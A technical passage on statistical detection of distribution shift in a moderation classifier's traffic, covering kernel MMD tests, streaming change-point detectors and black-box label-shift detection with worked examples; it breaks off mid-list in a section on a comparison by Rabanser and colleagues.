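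Larger samples have too many possible divisions to list, so software draws some of them at random. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* gives an example with 70 observations in each set and 2,000 random divisions. The number of draws also limits how small the p-value can be. With 99 random draws plus the actual division, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01.

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (Wei, Jalali and Sutherland, 2025) describes permutation as the usual way to set the threshold today. One variant keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for samples of any size. Like CUSUM, permutation relies on independent observations. Reposts make posts from the same day resemble each other more than posts from different days, so the actual split between the two sets can look unusual next to the shuffled ones even when the query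 distribution hasn't changed.

Five queries make an alarm possible, but detecting a realistic change takes many more. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference. For any fixed difference, the power of an MMD test with a characteristic kernel approaches 1 as the samples grow, but no test can guarantee a given power at a given sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this with a construction that also applies to the moderation platform. Suppose bots replaced all users and reposted messages drawn at random from a store of a million old posts. A sample of 1,000 new posts would contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and would then look exactly like 1,000 posts from real users.

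### The three tests of 2012

Gretton and colleagues did not use permutation in their original tests. Two of the three derive thresholds from general inequalities that hold for any distribution. With m observations a side, a kernel that never exceeds 1 and a false-alarm rate of at most α, the test based on McDiarmid's inequality raises an alarm when the biased estimate of MMD (not squared) reaches

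√(2/m) · (1 + √(2 log(1/α)))

The test based on Hoeffding's inequality uses the unbiased estimate of MMD² and the threshold

(4/√m) · √(log(1/α))

For α = 0.05 and 1,000 observations in each set, the two tests' thresholds for MMD² are 0.024 and 0.22. Neither test can raise an alarm with fewer than 12 observations in each set, because MMD² cannot exceed 2.

The remaining test estimates which values of MMD² would arise by chance in the given data. When nothing has changed, the unbiased estimate multiplied by the sample size approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables, each with its mean subtracted. The weights depend on the kernel and the distribution. To set the threshold, Gretton and colleagues approximated the upper tail of this sum by resampling the pooled data (the bootstrap) or by fitting a curve to the sum's moments. The threshold is exact only in the limit of large samples,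 but it is much lower than those of the other tests.

They compared the tests on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, with and without nerve spikes, and on measurements of gene activity in healthy and cancerous tissue. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each test missed a real difference at α = 0.05. It includes the classical t-test, which compares only means, as a baseline.

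| Data | Sample size | Dimensions | McDiarmid | Hoeffding | Bootstrap | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural recordings I | 4,000 | 63 | 38.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Neural recordings II | 1,000 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 3.3 | 100 |
| Healthy and tumour tissue | 25 | 12,600 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Cancer subtypes | 25 | 2,118 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

The general inequalities hold for the worst possible distribution, which made them almost useless on these data. The bootstrap version of the MMD test found nearly every difference, even with 25 samples and thousands of dimensions. An older test by Friedman and Rafsky, which links all the points into a tree and counts the links between the two samples, also found nearly every difference, missing at most 2.8% in any row.

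### The linear-time version

The full estimate compares every pair of observations. With 10,000 reference posts and 10,000 new ones, that is about 200 million kernel evaluations. Gretton and colleagues also propose a cheaper estimate, which takes two reference posts and two new posts at a time, computes

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

and never uses those four posts again. For the same data this takes 20,000 evaluations, and the program only has to remember a running average. The estimate is still unbiased and, being an average of independent terms, it follows a normal distribution in large samples, so its threshold is easy to calculate. For {0, 1} and {2, 3} it gives 0.60 if 0 is paired with 2 and 1 with 3, and 0.94 if the new numbers swap places. The full estimate is the average of the two.

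However, the linear-time estimate varies more. On three of four data sets, the linear version reached a given rate of missed differences with far less computation than the full version, but it needed far more data. On one of these three, census records, it still missed some differences at the largest sample size. Gretton and colleagues recommend the full version when data are scarce and the linear one when data are plentiful. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) left the linear version out of its power comparison because that version often has low power. For monitoring, the full version is usually better, because every extra query the test needs lengthens the detection delay, while 200 million kernel evaluations a day take little compute.

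### Choosing the width

MMD² approaches zero if the kernel is extremely narrow, because each post is then similar only to itself, or extremely wide, because all posts are then equally similar. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set the kernel's width, σ, to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which is 1.5 for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. This choice does not bias a permutation test, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the pooled sample.

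Gretton and colleagues call the median rule a heuristic, and it can fail badly when the difference is on a much smaller scale than the data as a whole. In a standard test case called Blob, both distributions have nine clusters in the same grid, but the clusters are round in one and stretched in various directions in the other. The median distance reflects the spacing of the grid, so the kernel is too wide to detect the difference in cluster shape. With a very wide kernel, MMD² depends on little more than the difference between the means. Traffic on the moderation platform may have a similar structure, with clusters for topics such as sport and politics, and coded slang may appear as a slight change inside one of them.

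### Loss of power in high dimensions

The results on gene activity suggested that high dimensions don't weaken kernel tests. So did a simulation by Gretton and colleagues, in which power hardly fell when they compared normal distributions with different means in up to 2,500 dimensions. Reddi and colleagues found that the simulation had shifted the mean by the same amount in every dimension, so each added dimension contributed more evidence and made the problem easier.

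Reddi and colleagues argued that a fair comparison across dimensions keeps the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant. This is the quantity D that governs CUSUM's detection delay. For normal distributions with unit variance, shifting the mean by 1 in a single dimension keeps it constant, because the other dimensions add only noise. In such simulations, the test's power fell as dimensions were added, for every kernel width they tried.

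Their formula shows why. For a width of √d, which is about the size the median rule would choose,

MMD² ≈ 1 / (e(d + 2))

so MMD² drops from 0.031 in ten dimensions to 0.0004 in 1,000, while the divergence stays at 0.5. The random error of the estimate shrinks as well, but by the variance formula of Wei and colleagues it shrinks only about twelvefold. The test then needs several times as many observations for the same power. With a width that stays fixed as dimensions are added, MMD² falls exponentially.

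The median rule was the best choice for normal distributions, but for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel it made MMD² exponentially small, and a width proportional to d worked much better. As dimensions are added, the true MMD moves closer to zero, so the same estimation accuracy is no longer enough to tell it apart from zero. Reddi and colleagues explain that this problem went unnoticed because the accuracy of a sample estimate does not depend on the dimension, which people took to mean that the test would keep its power.

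How much this matters for a classifier depends on the change. A tumour probably alters the activity of many genes at once, which would explain why 25 samples were enough. A change in traffic should be similarly easy to detect if it affects most of the numbers in an embedding, but hard if it affects only a few. Detection is harder still if only a small share of the queries has changed.

### Learning the kernel

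Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, replace the fixed kernel with one that a neural network learns for the comparison at hand:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

The network φ extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. The small constant ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if training goes wrong. Training maximises the estimate of MMD² divided by its standard deviation, because this ratio determines the test's power for large samples. Maximising MMD² alone would favour kernels that just produce larger numbers.

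A kernel chosen to separate two particular samples will separate them somewhat even if nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues therefore train the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 images that other researchers later collected as a new test set for the same classes. Image classifiers are noticeably less accurate on the newer images, but an earlier attempt to show that the two sets of images differ had failed. Liu and colleagues trained the kernel on 1,000 images from each set and tested on 1,031. At a significance level of 0.05, the learned kernel detected the difference in 74% of trials, compared with 32% for a Gaussian kernel whose width they optimised in the same way.

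A more familiar approach is to train a classifier to tell old queries from new ones and check whether its accuracy exceeds 50% on queries not used in training. Liu and colleagues prove that this is an MMD test with a particular kernel, which uses only the classifier's yes-or-no answers and not its confidence. This classifier test detected the difference in 45% of trials. But learning the kernel doesn't always help much. On particle-physics data with only four dimensions, the learned kernel had an average power of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for the optimised Gaussian kernel.

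For an operator, the main drawback is that training uses up new queries, which are scarce. Reference queries are plentiful, and Wei and colleagues developed a version of the test that makes full use of them. In the CIFAR comparison, again with 1,000 of the new images for training, its power was 0.67 with equal numbers of old and new images, 0.88 with twice as many old images as new, and 0.999 with eight times as many. A procedure that used the additional old images only for training, not for the test itself, reached 0.82. The benefit of extra reference queries is limited, because even an infinite reference sample only halves the random error of the estimate when nothing has changed.

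### Combining several kernels

Other researchers avoid splitting the data. In *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020) choose the kernel on the same data they test, and adjust the threshold to account for this. MMDAgg, a method by Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), runs tests with many kernel widths and raises an alarm if any of them passes a stricter cut-off, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level. On images, its power was close to that of tests that use neural networks.

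Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, merge the results of r kernels into a single number, which in its simplest form is

(1/λ) log[(1/r) Σ exp(λ MMD²ₖ)]

with the sum running over the kernels. For a large λ this is close to the largest MMD², and for a small λ it is close to the average. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains why the plain maximum works less well: it rises with every kernel added, relevant or not, and kernels with naturally large values dominate it. Biggs and colleagues also choose the kernels in a way that does not depend on which posts are old and which are new, so a permutation test stays valid on the full data.

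Adding more kernels does not always increase a test's power. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that some random selections of five kernels had more power on the Blob data than all 20 together, because similar kernels repeat the same information and weak ones add noise. Their method learns a set of kernels that are both powerful and different from one another. It outperformed MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and the single deep kernel on Blob and on two image comparisons, but it again requires splitting the data. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) instead presents a test that involves no learning and uses the whole sample.

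There is still no agreement on the best kernel. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reports that a kernel whose width stays fixed as the samples grow is not optimal for natural classes of differences, and that two different modifications make it optimal. An operator who doesn't know what change to expect can reasonably start with about ten widths and either MMDAgg or MMD-FUSE, since neither needs training. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which using 1,000 kernels instead of ten did not increase the test's power.

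With enough queries, a powerful test will detect even differences that don't matter. The distance computed with a characteristic kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and traffic from two different weeks never is. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) therefore tests whether the distance exceeds a chosen tolerance rather than whether it is zero. However, the tolerance applies to the distance between the input distributions, not to the classifier's error rate.

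All these tests compare two samples that have already been collected, so an operator who repeats one on each new batch of queries will get false alarms over time.

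## How can the kernel test watch a continuous stream?

If an operator runs a test at the 5% level on 100 separate batches of queries, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, even if nothing changes. A level of 0.05% would bring that chance below 5%, but it would keep rising as the stream continued past 100 batches. A permutation test at that level also needs about 2,000 shuffles of every batch.

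Batches also delay alarms, because a change early in the day goes unnoticed until the day's batch is complete. Most streaming detectors therefore test a window of the latest queries and move it forward one query at a time. Successive tests are strongly correlated. Two windows of 20 queries, one query apart, share 171 of their 190 pairs, so when one window gives a high MMD² by chance, the next probably does too. False alarms come in clusters, and the formula for separate batches no longer applies, so the threshold has to come from an analysis or a simulation of the whole stream.

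### A sliding window and many reference blocks

The simplest detector compares the latest B queries with B reference queries and raises an alarm when the estimated MMD² exceeds a threshold. Like a Shewhart chart, it uses no evidence from earlier windows. *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2015) compares the window with N separate blocks of reference queries instead of one, and averages the N estimates. Extra blocks make the average less noisy without requiring more new queries. The scan B-statistic is this average divided by its standard deviation when nothing has changed.

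Because of this division, the same threshold formula works for any kind of data. For a high threshold b, Li and colleagues approximate the average run length by e^(b²/2)/b times a factor that depends only on b and the window length. With a window of 20, a threshold of 3.4 gives an average run length of about 5,000 queries, and a threshold of 4.7 gives about a million.

The formula assumes that the statistic is normally distributed, but estimates of MMD² are skewed towards high values, so the calculated threshold tends to be too low. Li and colleagues checked this on recordings of background noise, using a version of the test for finished records. A false-alarm rate of 1% required a threshold of 4.85, but the formula gave 3.23. Their correction for skewness raised the calculated threshold to 4.61.

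They also simulated detection delays for a window of 20 and an average run length of 5,000, comparing the scan B-statistic with Hotelling's T², a classical test for changes in the mean. When the variance doubled in five of 20 dimensions, the scan B-statistic took 9.1 observations to detect the change and Hotelling's test took 25.5. Hotelling's test was faster for a shift in the mean, at 2.5 observations against 4.2. When a normal distribution changed to a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, Hotelling's test never raised an alarm within 50 observations. The scan B-statistic took 23 on average, but this counts only the runs in which it raised an alarm within 50, so the true average is longer.

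In *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm*, Wang (2024) repeated the simulations in ten dimensions and again found the kernel method better at detecting changes other than shifts in the mean. Using more reference blocks shortened the detection delay, while longer windows increased it because more new observations had to arrive before they made up much of the window. However, Wang tested large changes, such as a shift of a full standard deviation in every dimension, and a short window has too little data to reveal a small change.

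### Kernel CUSUM

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* avoids a fixed window by putting an estimate of MMD² into Page's recursion in place of the log-likelihood ratio. The operator chooses a threshold h and a small positive number δ, and the total starts at zero. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Wait for two new queries, x and x′, and draw two queries, y and y′, from the reference sample.
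2. Compute v = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y) − δ.
3. Add v to the total, and reset the total to zero if it is negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds h.

Before δ is subtracted, the value in step 2 is the linear-time estimate of MMD² from two queries on each side. It averages zero before a change and MMD² afterwards. The total therefore drifts by −δ per pair before the change and by MMD² − δ after it. If the MMD between the old and new distributions is below √δ, the drift stays negative after the change and the total can reach the threshold only by chance. A smaller δ makes smaller changes detectable but reduces the downward drift that prevents false alarms.

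The paper illustrates the algorithm with the same variance change as for ordinary CUSUM. With δ = 1/40 and h = 5, the alarm came 25 observations after the change, compared with 12 for ordinary CUSUM. This was a single simulated series, and the two thresholds allow very different rates of false alarms. For a kernel that never exceeds 1, the paper proves that

average run length ≥ 2(1 + δ/4)^(h/4)

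which is only 2.02 observations for these settings, whereas ordinary CUSUM's threshold of 10 guarantees 22,000. The true value is better than the bound. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, Siegmund's approximation gives a false alarm about every 300 observations and an average delay of about 95, so the illustrated run was a lucky one. To guarantee even 1,000 observations between false alarms, h would have to be about 4,000, and the delay would exceed 100,000 observations. In practice, the operator has to set the threshold by simulation.

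Kernel CUSUM would be too slow on the moderation platform. When a rare kind of post goes from a share r to a share r′ of traffic, the MMD² for all traffic is (r′ − r)² times the MMD² between the rare kind and the rest. Even if the MMD² between them is 0.5, which is large, the rise of coded slang from 2% to 10% produces an MMD² of only 0.08² × 0.5 = 0.0032. If the increments vary as much as in the variance example, δ is half of 0.0032 and the average run length is a million queries, the delay is about 180,000 posts, or 18 days. Reviewers who label 100 posts a day would detect the change within five days.

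This happens because the linear-time estimate uses each post in only one pair. It therefore uses 750 of the 1.1 million possible pairs in a batch of 1,500 posts, while the full estimate uses all of them. With the same kernel and a large reference sample, the full estimate's random error for 1,500 posts is about 0.00026 when nothing has changed. An MMD² of 0.0032 is 12 times as large, so the platform could detect the change from less than four hours of traffic. If the MMD² between coded and other posts were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the platform would need ten times as many posts.

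Kernel CUSUM is better suited to streams with large changes and a lot of data. For example, *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (Saravanan, Siehien and colleagues, 2024) applies it to simulations of protein folding.

### Trying every window length

*Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection* (Wei and Xie, 2022) combines the full estimate with CUSUM's search for the change point. At each query, the method computes the scan B-statistic for the last two queries, the last three, and so on up to the last w, and raises an alarm if the largest value exceeds a threshold. If the change came 30 queries ago, the window of 30 contains all the queries since the change and no earlier ones. A fixed window of 50 would also include 20 queries from before the change, which dilute the evidence.

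Successive windows share most of their pairs, so the program can reuse earlier sums. The work per query therefore grows with N times w², as it does for a single scan B-statistic with a window of w. With N = 5 reference blocks and w = 1,500, that is about 11 million simple operations per query. The moderation platform receives a post every nine seconds, so an ordinary computer could easily keep up.

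The maximum length still matters. In Wei and Xie's simulation of a change with w = 50, their statistic rose faster than the scan B-statistic, but both stopped rising after 50 new observations. If the threshold is above that plateau, more data will not help detect the change. They show that a w proportional to the logarithm of the average run length loses little compared with unlimited memory. But the constant depends on the change, and small changes require a much longer window.

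### Detectors that do not store queries

A faster approach approximates the kernel. MMD compares the averages of waves of every frequency under the two distributions, as its frequency formula shows. Random Fourier features are the values of a few hundred of these waves, with frequencies drawn at random according to the kernel's weights. Each query becomes a list of sines and cosines, and MMD is approximately the ordinary distance between the average lists for the two samples. A program can update an average with each query and then discard the query, which saves memory and protects users' privacy.

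*NEWMA* (Keriven, Garreau and Poli, 2018) keeps two exponentially weighted averages of these features, one that discounts old queries quickly and one that discounts them slowly, and raises an alarm when the averages are too far apart. It needs no reference sample. If the newest query has a weight of 0.01 in the fast average and 0.001 in the slow one, the detector in effect compares the last 255 queries with everything before them.

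The slow average also absorbs the new traffic, so the distance between the averages eventually shrinks. With these weights, it peaks at 70% of the true MMD 255 queries after a sudden change, and falls to 5% after 3,000 queries. If the threshold is above the peak, a lasting change will probably never cause an alarm. Gradual changes are even harder to detect. If coded slang takes 80 days to rise from 2% to 10%, its share in the two averages never differs by more than about 0.01 percentage points.

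*Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun, 2025) presents Online RFF-MMD, a detector that keeps the whole history in compressed form. It stores sums of random Fourier features for stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more queries, with longer stretches further in the past. When two stretches have the same length, it merges them. It then compares the queries before and after each boundary, so after a million queries, each step requires only about 20 comparisons. Because old data keep their full weight, a slow trend eventually becomes visible. An earlier detector, MMDEW, also uses exponentially growing windows, but without random features.

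*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) instead describes a detector, OKAFF, that adjusts how fast it forgets past queries based on the data. OKAFF compares each new query with a weighted average of past ones, forgetting slowly while they are similar and faster when they start to differ. It raises an alarm when the average similarity among the remembered queries leaves a set range around its normal value. With a Gaussian kernel, a pure shift in the mean leaves this average similarity unchanged in the long run, so OKAFF can detect such a shift only while its memory contains both old and new queries.

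| Detector | What it compares | What it keeps | Work per query | Control of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan B-statistic | Last B queries with N reference blocks | N + 1 blocks of B queries | Grows with N × B² | Approximate average run length |
| Kernel CUSUM | Pairs of new queries with pairs of reference queries | Running total, reference sample | Two kernel evaluations | Loose bound on average run length |
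| Online kernel CUSUM | Last 2 to w queries with N reference blocks | N + 1 blocks of w queries | Grows with N × w² | Approximate average run length |
| NEWMA | Fast average with slow average | Two averages of r features | Grows with r | Simulation, or a threshold that adapts to the stream |
| Online RFF-MMD | Recent with earlier queries, at about log₂ n boundaries after n queries | About log₂ n sums of r features | Grows with r × log n | Bound on average run length, or on ever raising a false alarm |
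| OKAFF | Average similarity with its normal value | A few averages of r features | Grows with r | Simulation |

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Another family of tests lets the operator check the evidence after every query and stop at any time. These tests rely on the same fair-game argument as CUSUM's run-length guarantee, whose general form is Ville's inequality. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on what each query will be like before it arrives, at odds that are fair as long as nothing has changed. An operator who raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream runs.

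Conformal test martingales turn this into a test that works without knowing the query distribution. "Martingale" is the mathematical term for wealth in a fair game. The program gives each query a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest earlier query, and ranks it against all scores so far. If the queries are independent and their distribution hasn't changed, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank. The bettor bets that some ranks will be more common than others.

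These tests can be slow to detect a late change because the bettor loses money while waiting for it. Suppose that coded posts always receive the highest strangeness scores. When they make up 2% of traffic, a fair bet on a rise to 10% multiplies the bettor's wealth by 5 for each coded post and by 0.918 for every other post. If the change is present from the start, the wealth reaches 20 times the original stake after about 36 posts. Before a change, it typically shrinks by 5% with every post. After one normal day, the bettor needs about 6,100 posts of the new traffic just to recover the original stake. After 100 normal days, recovering it takes about 61 days of new traffic. More cautious bets reduce the losses but also slow the gains. In a conformal test, new posts also enter the ranking, so similar posts gradually stop looking strange.

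E-detectors generalise CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts to dependent data. They solve the problem of past losses by starting a new bettor at every query. The alarm depends either on the wealth of the richest bettor, as in CUSUM, or on the total wealth of all bettors, as in Shiryaev-Roberts. As with CUSUM, raising the alarm when this wealth reaches a million guarantees an average run length of at least a million queries. But because new bettors keep arriving, one of them will almost certainly get lucky eventually, so the method no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

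*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses a trained classifier to place the bets. The operator collects examples of normal traffic and of one or more expected alternatives, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. As new queries arrive, the bettor wagers on whether the classifier will label the next query as normal or as the alternative it has predicted most often so far. Hsu and Shekhar also build a change detector from this test.

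The classifier's most frequent output for each type of traffic must be the correct label. This is realistic if machine-written text replaces human-written text, one of the applications Hsu and Shekhar have in mind, but it is a problem when coded slang becomes more common. An ordinary classifier trained to distinguish the old mix from the new would label coded posts as new and all others as old, so it would mislabel the 90% of new traffic that isn't coded.

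### The cost of never raising a false alarm

A 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm is much stricter than a minimum average run length. If 100 platforms ran such a detector forever and nothing changed on any of them, about five at most would ever have a false alarm. With an average run length of a million queries, all 100 could be expected to have one, typically within the first few months.

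Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun derive both kinds of threshold for Online RFF-MMD, so we can calculate how much the stricter guarantee delays an alarm. An average run length of a million queries requires a constant threshold of 7.5. The 5% limit requires a threshold that rises over time, reaching 8.6 at the millionth query and 9.7 at the billionth. The number of new queries needed for an alarm is roughly the square of the threshold divided by MMD². In the coded-slang example, this is about 17,000 posts with the constant threshold and 23,000 with the rising one. The stricter guarantee therefore delays the alarm by about 14 hours in this example, and by more if the change comes later.

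These delays are more than ten times the 1,500 posts calculated for a sliding window, because the thresholds are valid for every possible distribution. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun used simulated thresholds in their experiments. They prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm is limited, no detector can improve on their method's delay by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

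When a platform's traffic changes several times a year, the average run length is usually the more useful measure, because each genuine alarm leads to an investigation and a restart anyway. The stricter limit makes more sense where one false alarm would cause serious disruption, for example by automatically taking the classifier out of service.

### Which detector is fastest?

Published comparisons disagree. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun tested changes from a 20-dimensional normal distribution to a mixture of normals, a Laplace distribution or a uniform distribution, with 64 observations before the change. They also tested a stream of handwritten digits that changed from zeros to another digit. They set each detector's threshold by simulation to give the same average run length. Online RFF-MMD had a shorter detection delay than the scan B-statistic, online kernel CUSUM and NEWMA in every case,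 even though the scan B-statistic and online kernel CUSUM received 1,000 reference observations in advance.

*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* found no overall winner in similar simulations with 250 warm-up observations. Most methods detected shifts in the mean in fewer than about ten observations. OKAFF was the most consistent when variances changed, and MMDEW was usually fastest for mixtures of normals but sometimes missed other changes. In a harder experiment, the detectors had only 50 warm-up observations and the change came after 100. All thresholds adapted to the data and gave an average run length of about 500. The table shows the average delay and, in brackets, the share of runs with a correct detection within 1,000 observations and no earlier false alarm.

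| Change in all 20 dimensions | OKAFF | NEWMA | Online RFF-MMD | MMDEW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from 0 to 1 | 9.1 (95%) | 764 (58%) | 4.1 (91%) | 179 (78%) |
| Mean from 0 to −4 | 3.4 (93%) | 72 (58%) | 1.0 (89%) | 1.0 (84%) |
| Variance from 1 to 0.3 | 12.7 (94%) | 861 (59%) | 25.0 (88%) | 671 (83%) |
| Variance from 1 to 2.5 | 6.3 (94%) | 808 (62%) | 4.6 (91%) | 2.1 (90%) |

NEWMA failed mostly by raising false alarms before the change, which it did in about 40% of runs. If false alarms came at a constant rate, an average run length of 500 would mean that only 18% of runs had one in the first 100 observations. NEWMA's came disproportionately early, presumably because its averages had not yet settled. This illustrates Frisen's warning that detectors with the same average run length can behave very differently.

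Each paper's own method did well in its own tests, so the rankings deserve some caution. The simulated changes are also much larger than those likely in a classifier's inputs. The digit stream changed completely, and in the mixtures whose proportions the papers give, at least 60% of the observations were of a new kind, compared with 8% on the moderation platform. Delays of five or ten observations in these tables are therefore a poor guide to how long coded slang would go undetected.

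### Reposts, daily cycles and window length

The run-length guarantees for these kernel detectors assume independent observations, and the Kernel CUSUM paper leaves dependent data to future work. Reposts violate this assumption. With the kernel used above, if copies of a single viral post make up 5% of a window of 1,500 posts, they raise MMD² by about 0.001, four times the random error. Removing exact copies before the test solves this problem, but posts from a long argument on one topic would still be dependent.

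A more general remedy is to run the detector on old traffic in its original order and set the threshold based on how often it raises an alarm. This needs a long record, since 100 days of traffic contain only about one false alarm if the average run length is 100 days. The operator can make longer test streams by shuffling whole days, which preserves the correlations within each day. Shuffling individual posts would destroy those correlations and make the threshold too low.

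Daily cycles cause regular false alarms when the window is shorter than the cycle. A window of 1,500 posts covers less than four hours, so at night it contains only night-time traffic, while the reference sample covers the whole day. NEWMA, with the weights given above, compares roughly the last 37 minutes with the few hours before that, and could react to every morning rush. A window of exactly one day or one week removes the problem but delays the alarm. Alternatively, the operator can compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. Ten weeks of traffic provide about 4,000 reference posts for each hour of the week.

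The smaller the change to be detected, the longer the window must be. The random error of the full estimate is inversely proportional to the number of queries in the window, while MMD² is proportional to the square of the change in a group's share, so detecting a rise of four percentage points instead of eight requires a window four times as long. An operator who doesn't know how large a change to expect can use Wei and Xie's method, with a maximum window length chosen for the smallest change that matters, or Online RFF-MMD, which has no window to choose.

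If a long window is impossible, a more robust statistic may help. *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (Ray Choudhury and Xie, 2026) compares each dimension separately and averages the results, using a kernel that records only whether one value lies between two others. The statistic works with small samples and extreme values, and it requires no choice of kernel width. But it cannot detect a change in how the dimensions relate to one another if each dimension's own distribution stays the same. In a classifier's embeddings, it could therefore miss a new combination of familiar features.

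## Should the detector watch inputs, embeddings or classifier outputs?

A detector can compare queries, their embeddings, or only the classifier's answers. This choice can matter as much as the choice of test. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results on the same data depending on how the operator represents it.

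If the densities were known, watching the raw inputs would be best, because CUSUM detects a change faster when the divergence D is larger, and D is never larger for a summary of the inputs than for the inputs themselves. But the densities of texts and images are unknown, and irrelevant dimensions weaken a test. A summary helps if it discards more noise than signal, and whether it does depends on the change.

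### The options

Raw inputs need no preparation if they are images or records with fixed fields. Text is not a fixed-length list of numbers, so the operator has to count words or use a string kernel. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the reference data vary most and keeps each input's position along the first few. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The detector uses those numbers.

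Embeddings can come from the deployed classifier or from a general-purpose network (an encoder). The classifier's output probabilities are a much smaller summary, with one number per class, and the operator already has them. The operator can also train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell old queries from new ones. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) groups these options into two dominant approaches: comparing features, either directly or with a domain classifier, and comparing predictions.

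### Black-box shift detection

There is a proof that comparing predictions works for label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a classifier that finds pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays for months and then in 5% in January. They call their method black-box shift detection because it uses only the classifier's predictions.

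Let ŷ be the classifier's prediction, p the old distribution and q the new one. Under label shift, each class looks the same as before. The classifier is also the same, so it gives each answer as often as before to members of a given class:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

Adding up over the classes gives the new distribution of predictions:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The probabilities p(ŷ|y) form the classifier's confusion matrix, which the operator can estimate from labelled reference data. The change in the distribution of predictions equals this matrix times the change in class frequencies. If the matrix is invertible, the distribution of predictions therefore changes if and only if the class frequencies change. The proof also requires that every class in the new traffic occurred in the reference data.

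Take the earlier classifier that flags 80% of abusive posts and 2% of harmless ones. If a is the share of abusive posts, the share of posts it flags is

0.80a + 0.02(1 − a) = 0.02 + 0.78a

When abuse rises from 5% to 20% of traffic, the flagged share rises from 5.9% to 17.6%, or from 590 to 1,760 posts a day. The operator can recover the new share of abuse by solving the equation for a: (0.176 − 0.02)/0.78 = 0.20. A CUSUM designed for this change, with a guaranteed average run length of a million posts, would raise an alarm after about 170 posts. If it used the true label of every post, it would need about 100.

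Detection can work with an inaccurate classifier, but it takes longer. Suppose the classifier flags 30% of abusive posts and 20% of harmless ones. The same change then raises the flagged share only from 20.5% to 22%, and the alarm takes about 20,000 posts, or two days. If the classifier flags both classes equally often, the confusion matrix is not invertible and the flagged share never moves. This can also happen when the classifier never predicts a rare class. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging the class with another or using the predicted probabilities, since the classifier may still give the class a higher probability on its own members than on others.

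Lipton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, by removing some of the fives from the reference data. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the classifier's outputs. This test finds the cut-off where the share of values below it differs most between two samples. When they removed half of the fives, the test had more power than a kernel test on the pixels and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels.

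### When the label-shift assumption fails

Suppose abuse again rises from 5% to 20% of traffic, but all the additional abuse is in a new slang that the classifier flags only 2% of the time, as it does harmless posts. The flagged share is now

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.059

which is exactly what it was before. The operator would conclude that abuse was still at 5%, while the error rate had risen from 2.9% to 17.3%. A test on the full probabilities might detect the change, but only if the slang got different scores from harmless posts.

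The opposite mistake is also possible. If a harmless joke format spreads and the classifier begins to flag 14.3% of harmless posts instead of 2%, the flagged share of all posts rises to 17.6% without any increase in abuse. The alarm correctly signals a change in the inputs, since a fixed classifier's predictions can't change otherwise, but the operator would wrongly blame a wave of abuse.

Lipton and colleagues propose that the operator estimate the new class frequencies from the predictions, reweight the reference sample to match them, and compare it with the new queries in a kernel test. If the samples still differ, something other than the class frequencies has changed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, built a similar procedure that uses embeddings. With 1,000 new images, it correctly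 identified 95% of pure label shifts on average.

### The comparison by Rabanser and colleagues

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well black-box shift detection works on other kinds of shift. They used MNIST and the photographs in CIFAR-10, each of which has ten classes. They left the reference images alone and altered the new ones in ten ways:

- three strengths of random noise
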